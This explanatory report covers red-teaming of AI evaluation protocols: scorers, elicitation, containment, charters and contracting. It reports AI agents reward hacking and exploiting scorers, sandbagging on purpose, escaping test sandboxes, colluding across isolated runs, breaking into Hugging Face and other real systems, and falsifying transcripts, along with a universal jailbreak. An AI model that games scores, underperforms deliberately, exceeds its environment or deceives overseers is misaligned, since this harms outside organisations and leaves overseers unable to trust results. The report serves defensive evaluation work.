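# Red-teaming programmes for AI evaluation protocols

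## What an evaluation protocol is and how it can give a wrong answer

An evaluation protocol is the whole procedure that turns tests of an AI system into a conclusion about that system. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers use protocols to judge whether a model can do something dangerous or whether its safeguards hold, and the results inform decisions about release. A protocol can be wrong, and one way to find out is to have somebody attack it. In a red-teaming programme, the organisation that owns the protocol (the sponsor) assigns people or programs (the red team) to make it give a wrong answer. A break is a demonstrated way in which the protocol gives a wrong result or acts outside its permitted environment.

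Most published red-teaming methods are for attacking models. A sponsor who wants a red team to attack an evaluation has to adapt those methods, so it helps to know first which parts of an evaluation can be attacked.

### The parts of a protocol

SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, is a convenient case to examine because OpenAI has published how it built the test, what it used the test for and, later, why it stopped using it.

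A protocol begins with a claim, and the first possible error is to make that claim broader than the test can support. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) tied SWE-bench to the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for tracking catastrophic risks. Completing software tasks without human help was a key component of the framework's "Medium" level of model autonomy. OpenAI partly acknowledged the problem at the time, writing that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of that risk level and needed to be used with other tests. Evidence for one kind of claim is often poor evidence for another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds that need different set-ups: that a system can do a task when testers draw out its best performance, that one system beats another under equal conditions, and that safeguards withstand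 a given attack.

The next part is the task set, in this case 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a reported issue with the code as it was before the project's developers resolved the issue. Tasks can be impossible as stated, or may not represent what the claim is about. If they are public, the answers may also have been in the model's training data.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and the most common mistake is doing too little of it. A model works on coding tasks through a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives it tools, prompts and memory. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench coding test, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

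The environment is everything the model can see and change while it works. In this example, it is a container that holds the project's code. Capable models fail when a tool they need is missing, and weak models can pass if the environment gives them access to the answers or the scorer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect published cases of both problems. In some of these cases, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks.

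The scorer marks each attempt as passed or failed. It can be a set of tests, a script, or a human or AI judge. SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of automated tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. A scorer can err by rejecting correct work or by accepting incorrect work.

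A decision rule then turns many marks into one answer. It sets the threshold, how to treat disputed attempts and how much to allow for chance. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, showed in June how much the answer can depend on this rule. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, marking attempts at cheating as failures gave about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. Chance alone can also leave it unclear which side of a threshold the true rate falls on. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are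 compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between 41.7% and 58.3%.

The last part is the report, where the typical error is leaving something out. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A reader who sees only the score will probably take it as the best the model can do. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that budget.

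Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, summarise the middle of this list as P = {E, I, S, V}: environment, information flow, scoring function and verification mechanism. The verification mechanism supplies evidence that the model earned its credit in the intended way. On their account, a score supports a claim about a capability only while the model needs that capability to get the score. A red team can test this condition by looking for a way to get the score without the capability. The condition doesn't cover capable models that fail, or valid scores that are judged against a bad threshold or reported misleadingly.

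### Red-teaming a model and red-teaming its evaluation

UK AISI's experts attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to test its safeguards. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked evaluations with BenchJack, a program that directs coding agents to look for ways of scoring on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. A sponsor can learn from this that a high score on those benchmarks, taken alone, is weak evidence of ability, but not how well any model writes code.

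Red-teaming a model and red-teaming its evaluation overlap in practice. A safeguard test is itself an evaluation protocol, and it makes the safeguards look stronger than they are if the attackers have too little time or too few tools. A red team aimed at the evaluation would therefore check whether those attackers had enough time and tools. The two exercises differ in whether a successful attack changes a conclusion about the model or about the test.

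### False highs, false lows and containment failures

A false high is a score above what the system's real ability or behaviour warrants. One cause is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon METR first estimated at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

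Another cause is leaked answers, which the model recalls from training or finds during the test. Shao and colleagues measure the resulting inflation as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score a system gets through a shortcut minus its score on the same task without the shortcut. On a subset of Frontier Science, a set of research problems, models could find the source papers and copy from them, and G was 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another benchmark, G was 1.00 because the scorer gave full marks to an empty submission. The model needed no strategy to get that score, so a sponsor who looks only for cheating would miss this flaw.

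A false low is a score below what the system's ability or behaviour warrants. Causes include weak elicitation and scorers that reject correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a METR task suite, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, left performance under-elicited by nearly 50% on a measure that requires success in all five attempts.

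Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, also produces falsely low scores. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. When Apollo Research, a safety evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, the model answered correctly. However, 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness, against 0% in comparison runs, so OpenAI advises against reading too much into the good result.

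In a containment failure, the system under test acts outside its permitted environment. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, illustrate this with an invented benchmark, BrokenBench, which asks an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) to find security flaws in programs inside containers. The agent escapes its container, reads the answers on the host machine and returns them without analysing any of the programs. Its unauthorised access to the host is arguably a worse problem than the false score. Real containment failures occurred in 2026. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target inside it, because otherwise breaking the environment is the easier task.

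How much harm an error does depends on what the score measures.

| What the score measures | Wrong decision after a false high | Wrong decision after a false low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dangerous capability | Restricting or delaying a model that does not need it | Releasing a model without safeguards that it needs |
| Good behaviour, or the strength of safeguards | Releasing a system that misbehaves or that attackers can misuse | Reworking a system that was already sound |
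| Usefulness at ordinary work | Relying on a tool that cannot do the job | Passing over a tool that can |

The same defect can make a score too low or too high, depending on what is being tested. Too little effort in elicitation lowers a capability score, while too little effort in an attack raises a safeguard score. Even small differences in how an attack is carried out can change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model and got success rates from 71% to 85% by varying only implementation details that a competent researcher might reasonably choose. A containment failure also undermines the separate decision about whether it is safe to run the test at all, and a mistake in that decision may harm people outside the sponsor's organisation.

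### OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks

Two audits by OpenAI measured how common faults were in tasks and scorers. The company published the first, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, in February 2026. It covered the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or problem description for at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

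Most of these faults were tests that required more than the problem description specified. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific, unstated implementation details. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out; one problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The remaining faulty problems, 5.1% of those audited, had various other defects.

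OpenAI reports on its own page that the tests reject functionally correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Wang and colleagues later described the same audit as showing the opposite fault, that incorrect solutions could pass the tests, which would make scores too high.

The 138 problems were also not a random sample. They were problems that a strong model often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing, so the share of faults among them should be higher than in the whole set. The audit therefore doesn't show that 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified is broken, but it supports a lower bound of 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the 500. The sample will also contain few tests that accept incorrect work, however many the benchmark has, because those tests record incorrect work as a success.

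OpenAI used a different method to find a cause of false highs in the same benchmark. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task over 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the problem for at least some tasks. When an over-strict test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that has seen the original fix can pass while an equally able model that hasn't seen it fails, so part of the score measures exposure to the benchmark.

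Passing the tests also doesn't show that a solution is good enough to use. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR cautions that the result does not establish a limit on the agents' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. OpenAI's audit showed that the benchmark can reject correct fixes, and METR's result shows that it can also overstate how useful the agents are.

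In February OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, withdrew that recommendation. For the audit it reports, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which were then reviewed in two ways. One review, in which AI agents ran tests and inspected the code and a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The other, in which five engineers examined each task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review checked the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so this estimate depends on the filter having missed few broken tasks.

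The faults included over-strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two. OpenAI also found low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The reviews disagreed most about these tests. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

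Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of tasks are broken, sound tasks make up only 65.9% to 72.6% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task would still need another 8 to 14 percentage points from broken tasks to reach 80.3%. OpenAI's figures don't show whether those passes came from lenient tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers. Leaked answers may explain some of them. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June after finding that some models copied the correct fix from a project's stored history.

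### Why quality review misses what an attacker finds

SWE-bench Verified was the product of a careful review. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 problems from the original benchmark. Three developers labelled each problem, and the most severe label counted. This process removed 68.3% of the problems. The developers mainly judged whether the description was too vague to be fair and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A developer who noticed that a test was easy to game could report it in a free-text box for other major issues.

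Both questions are about correct work. To answer them, a reviewer takes a sensible solution, often the original developer's, and asks whether it would pass. An attacker asks whether any incorrect submission would pass, and the form had no label for that. BenchJack later got near-perfect results on SWE-bench Verified because the scorer relied on test output that a submission could alter. This is one of eight recurring classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues list. The fault was in the boundary between the submission and the scorer, which was the same for every task. Reading descriptions and tests one task at a time is a poor way to find such a fault, and more reviewers with the same form would probably not have helped.

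In BrokenBench, a simpler case, the scorer checks only that a crash occurred. A reviewer who tests it with a real vulnerability sees a crash and a pass, and has no reason to look further. In the example by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the agent writes a buggy analysis tool, the tool crashes, and the scorer counts the crash as a discovered vulnerability. Ordinary use more readily reveals the opposite fault, where a scorer rejects correct work, because people investigate when good models fail and few investigate a success.

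*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) states that a scorer should test exactly what the task statement declares, and that its designers should check this with both positive and negative cases. Positive cases are needed too, since the paper found eight valid solutions that the scorers of OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, had failed to recognise.

*EnvOS* (2026) applies the two-sided check to an evaluation of computer-use agents. Its builders fed their evaluation pipeline 10 valid records and 26 that they had corrupted. The pipeline accepted all 10 valid records, caught 24 of the corruptions (one under the wrong class) and gave no verdict on the other two. These results are good, but the builders had made the corrupted records themselves. In a further trial, a separate model wrote 28 cases that the AI agents behind the pipeline had not seen. The component that scores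 outcomes gave the expected verdict on all 28, while a replay of the evaluator's own archived checks did so on only 10. No independent team took part in either trial, so even the harder second trial may overstate how well the pipeline works.

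## Setting the scope, the attacker's access and the safety rules

An independent red team needs a written charter before it starts, stating what it is to attack, how much it may see and where it must stop. A sponsor can borrow parts of the charter from the terms of an investigation into a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned about the agents in six days at OpenAI's offices. Although they were investigating an incident rather than attacking a protocol, they also had to agree with OpenAI on which questions to examine, what access they would have and what to exclude.

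In an invented example, a public institute runs an agent on 200 computer-security tasks. A script marks each attempt, and the institute recommends extra safeguards if the agent solves at least 80 tasks (40%). The institute now wants a red team to attack this protocol.

### What the charter has to settle

The charter should name the claim that the red team will attack. The institute could choose the count of solved tasks, or the recommendation that follows from it. Attacking the recommendation is broader, because it lets the red team question whether the 200 tasks represent the danger and whether 40% is a sensible threshold. A sponsor can limit the attack to its scorer, but it can't then claim that the whole protocol withstood the attack.

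The charter also has to identify the exact version of the protocol. The evaluation in the July incident was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents expected, based on the benchmark's paper, that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version contained no such check. A red team working from the published description would have attacked a stricter protocol than the one OpenAI was running.

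A break needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. The institute's definition should cover both scores that are falsely high and scores that are falsely low. The size of the error also matters, because the institute acts on a threshold. If a flaw gives the agent three passes it hasn't earned, the recommendation changes only when the true count is 77, 78 or 79. If it gives the agent fifty, the recommendation changes for any true count from 30 to 79. The charter can count both flaws as breaks but require a faster response to the larger one.

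Someone other than the protocol's builders and the red team should decide whether a finding counts, because the builders have a reason to dismiss it and the red team has a reason to inflate it. Even careful, neutral judges disagree, as OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro did about low-coverage tests. Adjudicators should also record the cause of a break, since the repair depends on it. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the July incident that the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the sponsor should protect its answers better, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, it should examine what the agents believed about the scorer and why.

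A finding also needs an owner and a deadline. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded an internal service. OpenAI then took the service offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another.

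OpenAI has since adopted a rule that a sponsor could copy. Teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default matters more than the exact time limit, because an uncertain person on call no longer has to justify stopping. The charter should separately name who may restart the work, since closing one known hole in early July did not make the restart safe.

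Outsiders cannot check claims about matters excluded from an investigation's scope. Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions, mostly about 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's response to the incident. Readers have only OpenAI's word that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. OpenAI had arranged for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, but twice invited them back after they raised questions about the data and its gaps. A charter should therefore say how the red team can request more access and who must respond.

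### Attackers by knowledge, resources and motive

A blind attacker sees what the tested model would see: the task, the tools and the environment. A source-aware attacker can also read the scorer's code. An insider also knows how staff run the protocol day to day, including which attempts they discard and which settings they change.

| Attacker | Best placed to show | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
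| Blind | Shortcuts and exits that a tested model could find by itself | Scorer errors that ordinary attempts rarely trigger |
| Source-aware | Rules in the scorer that accept wrong work or reject correct work | Decisions that staff make by hand |
| Insider | Discarded runs, undocumented settings and selective reporting | Flaws in assumptions that the insider shares with the builders |

A break by a blind attacker is the best evidence that a tested model could do the same. A source-aware attacker will usually find more breaks, but some may depend on knowledge that no tested model has. In practice, it is hard to keep the two kinds of attacker separate. Within hours of contacting each other, the ExploitGym agents worked out how to produce the expected answer for any of their tasks. An institute that has published its scorer, or described it in detail, should assume that a capable model can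 become source-aware during the test.

An attacker also needs resources comparable to those of the system it imitates. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments and meant to isolate them from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Even a highly skilled red team would not discover this kind of weakness if it ran one agent at a time.

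The attacker's motive largely determines whether scores come out too high or too low. A model that seeks a high score pushes the result up. A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards wants a low score, because it passes the institute's test by scoring below 80. It could supply a poorly configured agent or choose the most convenient of several runs, and such choices can be hard to see from outside. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a newsletter, cites a count of 27 private model variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. Testing many variants is not misconduct, but it gives a developer a choice of results to report. To imitate such a developer, the institute can ask part of its red team to keep a strong agent's score below 80 without breaking any written rule of the protocol, and use each success to identify a missing rule.

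A careless operator has no preferred result and can cause errors in either direction. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which a misconfigured prompt led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task by the intended route. A red team can imitate careless operators by deliberately making ordinary mistakes, such as loading an old prompt or leaving out a tool, and recording whether any check in the protocol catches them.

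### What each level of access can reveal

A red team can often prove a false high just by reading the scorer. Proving a false low usually also requires access to the model, because the team has to show that the model can do better than its score. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The scheme is meant for people who test a model, so applying it to people who attack the test is an extension.

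Access Level 1 (AL1) lets evaluators query the model and read its reasoning. They can use versions without safety training and turn off the filters on inputs and outputs. The developer also gives them the system prompt, a list of safeguards and brief assertions about its own test results. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find only obvious vulnerabilities. AL1 is enough for a protocol's red team to try better prompts and tools and see whether the score rises. The model's reasoning can also help the team tell a refusal from a real inability.

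AL2 adds fine-tuning, or further training, on the evaluators' own data. This can reveal abilities that prompting does not, so it is a stronger check for false lows. Evaluators can also see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. These make estimates less noisy, so a red team needs fewer runs to tell a real change in score from chance. The developer describes its evaluation methods in detail, so the red team can compare the written procedure with what staff did.

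AL3 gives evaluators access to the model's internal activity and the developer's full evaluation reports and transcripts. The transcripts can show whether a poor result came from the model's limits or from inadequate testing, and the internal activity may help identify sandbagging. The case for this level rests on research with openly available models. When the paper appeared in January 2026, its authors knew of no outside evaluators who had piloted such access on a closed model.

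Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed information loses value when evaluators have no time to use it, and that one form of access rarely replaces another. AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 gives them more. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Deeper access also increases the damage from a leak, so the paper recommends accounts that expire, permissions limited to each person's role, and records of who opened what.

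The institute can give the red team its scorer today, but it needs consent from the developer who owns the model for fine-tuning or internal access. The institute has to secure that consent in the contract before the work begins. If the developer refuses, the red team can still test thoroughly for false highs, but the charter should say that the search for false lows was weaker.

Some flaws lie in what the developer did before the test, and a snapshot of the finished model will not show them. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders review training runs at three depths: intermediate versions of the model, then the training data, then the developer's decisions, including each change made during training and the reason for it. MINT Research summarise the concern that a developer who repeatedly sees bad reasoning and trains on better-looking examples may end up close to training the model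 to look good to its inspectors. This could happen even if each correction were reasonable on its own.

### Hiding the questions from the developer

An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's interface reveals the questions to the developer, who could then train on them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing organisation, avoided this in a pilot published in August 2026. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the consortium MLCommons.

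According to MINT Research, both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights then entered a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither side published a safety score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts.

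The design protects against a developer who wants a passing result, but the pilot still required some trust in Google. Some of the company's proprietary code stayed in the system, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and verified the evidence of which code had run. A red team would probably attack those two points first. The pilot's technical report puts the extra computing cost below 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements, and says that legal agreements and code review cost more. The pilot used a model small enough to run on a single processor, so larger models have yet to be tried.

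Hiding the prompts does not fix a scorer that accepts wrong answers, and it leaves fewer outsiders able to notice the fault. A source-aware red team therefore has to see questions that the developer must not see. The charter should forbid team members to share these questions and should bar anyone who also works for the developer from seeing them.

### The containment failures of 2026

A red team testing a protocol looks for routes the protocol's designers did not intend. In 2026, agents in ordinary evaluations looked for such routes without being told to, and reached real people and companies. A sponsor who tells agents to look for them should expect the risk to be higher.

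OpenAI designed the environment in the July incident without direct internet access. The agents got out through flaws in a shared internal service and used login details they found online to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and messages that drew other agents in.

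OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. All three involved the evaluation environment of Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the answer. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and in another a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised this and continued.

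UK AISI gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. No agent broke out of the sandbox, but AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and the other two came from one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

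A short trial can easily miss this behaviour. If runs were independent and 10 in 122 contained an unsanctioned action, the probability of seeing none in ten runs would be (1 − 10/122)^10, or about 43%. In Anthropic's review, the three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. A direct check of the network connection could have revealed that problem, but no practical number of trial runs would have.

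### Rules of engagement

The red team should attack a separate copy of the protocol, with its own accounts and no route to the live evaluation. Cutting the direct internet connection is not enough, because OpenAI had done that and the agents could still reach a shared service with internet access. OpenAI's new design puts one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of machines, so that a single failure does not defeat both sets.

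Network access should be closed by default, and somebody should test the block from inside the copy before work starts. Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have exposed the open connection sooner. However, a real attacker has the internet, so an agent tested without it may get a falsely low score. UK AISI allowed access for this reason, but it now plans finer controls and will require a specific justification each time. A red team attacking a protocol loses less without internet access, because it can usually demonstrate a flaw with local stand-ins for outside services.

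The agents' instructions should list which systems are in and out of scope. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had specified this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tools and system prompt from its public products reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These results are a reason to write clear instructions, but not to relax the network controls. AISI likewise says that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.

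Stop conditions have to be observable while the run is in progress. UK AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it only after it had happened. A run should stop on any connection to an unlisted address, any use of a login that the sponsor did not issue, or any contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If they are right, the sponsor has to prepare for containment to fail as well as try to prevent it from failing.

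Logs belong on a system that the agents cannot reach, since Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The sponsor should also keep the logs for months. In late July, Anthropic was able to find incidents from April because it still had the records.

Outsiders affected by an incident may not know it has happened. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A charter should set a deadline for notification and name the person responsible for it, so that nobody has to work this out during an incident.

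The red team has to clean up between runs as well as at the end. In UK AISI's evaluation, later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. At OpenAI, agents in a separate run on 19 July regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left. Leftovers also make the results less reliable, because a later agent's result may depend on an earlier agent's work.

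### A one-page charter for the invented case

The institute's charter takes its 20-day working period from the European code and its 30-minute rule from OpenAI. The other deadlines are illustrative.

| Item | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Claim under attack | The protocol correctly decides whether the agent can solve at least 80 of the 200 tasks. The charter covers one dated copy of the tasks, prompts, scorer and decision rule. The choice of 40% as the threshold is outside this exercise. |
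| Break | A pass for work that does not do the task; a fail for work that does; a set-up that hides an agent's ability; an ambiguous rule that permits both recommendations; any action outside the test environment. The red team must reproduce a scoring break on a clean copy. |
| Attackers | A blind team, a source-aware team and one insider who did not build the protocol. Each tries to lift a weak agent to 80 and to hold a strong agent below 80. They have 20 working days and at least the computing budget of the original test. |
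| Model access | Queries with filters off, and the model's reasoning. Fine-tuning if the developer agrees; if not, the report states the gap. |
| Adjudication | Two reviewers from outside both teams rule within five working days. An outside specialist settles disagreements. |
| Duty to act | The head of evaluations repairs the flaw, qualifies the result or withdraws it within ten working days. If the break could move the count across 80, the institute suspends its recommendation immediately. |
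| Out of bounds | The live evaluation, the developer's systems, the public internet, and any attempt to deceive people outside the exercise. Nobody gives test questions to the developer. |
| Environment | Isolated machines, separate accounts and two independent network barriers. The safety officer tests the barriers before the first run and confirms that each task has a working solution. |
| Stopping | Anyone may stop a run. The safety officer pauses it if nobody can explain an alert within 30 minutes. Only the institute's director may approve a restart, after reading a written account of the cause. |
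| Records and repair | Logs go to a separate system, and the institute keeps them for a year. The safety officer notifies affected outsiders within 24 hours and has the copy rebuilt after every run. |

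## Choosing and contracting a red team

Once the charter is written, the sponsor needs people to carry out the attack and a contract that holds everyone to the charter's terms. Nearly all the terms published by AI companies and evaluators concern outside tests of models or of the software that monitors them. When OpenAI brings in outside testers, it owns the model and usually pays for the work. In the invented case from the last section, the institute pays but a separate developer owns the model, and each may want control over what the red team publishes.

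### Five arrangements

A sponsor can use its own staff, hire a specialist contractor, work with an academic group, admit embedded evaluators, or open the attack to anyone through a bounty or challenge. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an organisation with access to its internal systems. The ratings below are judgements about a typical case.

| Arrangement | Cost structure | Depth of access | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Protocol flaws it suits |
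| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | Salaries | Everything, including unwritten habits | Low | Days | High | Discarded runs, undocumented settings |
| Specialist contractor | Fee per engagement | What the contract lists | Medium | Weeks | High | Scorer errors, weak elicitation, poor containment |
| Academic group | Mostly grants and computing credits | Usually documents and released models | High if it can publish | Months | Low | Claims that are too broad, bad statistics, unrepresentative tasks |
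| Embedded evaluator | A fee or none, plus devices, computing and staff time | Internal code, records and some staff | Medium | Months, including negotiation | High | Differences between the written procedure and what staff do |
| Open bounty or challenge | Prizes and judging | A public copy | High | First reports in days, then uneven | Very low | Shortcuts that the sponsor's usual testers would not think of |

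Staff who did not build the protocol can start quickly and know things that no document records, but they often answer to the same managers as the builders. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show that a company can publicly report serious faults in a test it has built or recommended. However, OpenAI chose what to audit and when to publish.

Contractors bring experience from other clients, but they can carry mistakes from one client to the next. Irregular ran the test environment in Anthropic's three incidents. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfiguration let models reach the public internet from an Irregular evaluation that was also supposed to be isolated. A sponsor should ask which parts of its protocol a contractor helped build, and have a different team attack those parts.

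Academic groups may cost the sponsor little, but they need to publish and they work to their own timetable. They are suited to finding flaws that reading and calculation can reveal, such as a threshold that makes no allowance for chance. OpenAI has used outside reviewers in a similar way. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, it trained them further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked third parties to review its methods and results over several weeks (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). It changed the training process in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

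This review resembles what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a confirmatory assessment, which examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether those tests support its conclusions. The review is probably the closest thing to a protocol red team in OpenAI's account. People who only read about a protocol can miss a flaw that appears when somebody runs the scorer, so at least one team should be able to run it.

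A bounty attracts people whom the sponsor wouldn't have thought to hire. The sponsor pays prizes only for accepted breaks, but somebody has to judge every submission, including the duplicates and mistakes. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that the two organisations launched a $500,000 challenge about scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. That challenge was about models, whereas entrants who attack a protocol need a copy of it, and any test questions published with it are no longer secret. The institute could release its scorer with a few invented tasks and keep the 200 real ones back. If nobody reports a break, the institute still won't know how hard anyone tried, so an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the protocol is sound.

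The institute would probably do best with a combination. A member of staff who did not build the protocol can be the insider that the charter requires. A contractor can supply the blind and source-aware teams, as long as those two teams have no contact. The institute could add a small bounty once it has repaired the flaws these teams find.

### The embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026

Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. This second argument applies directly to protocols.

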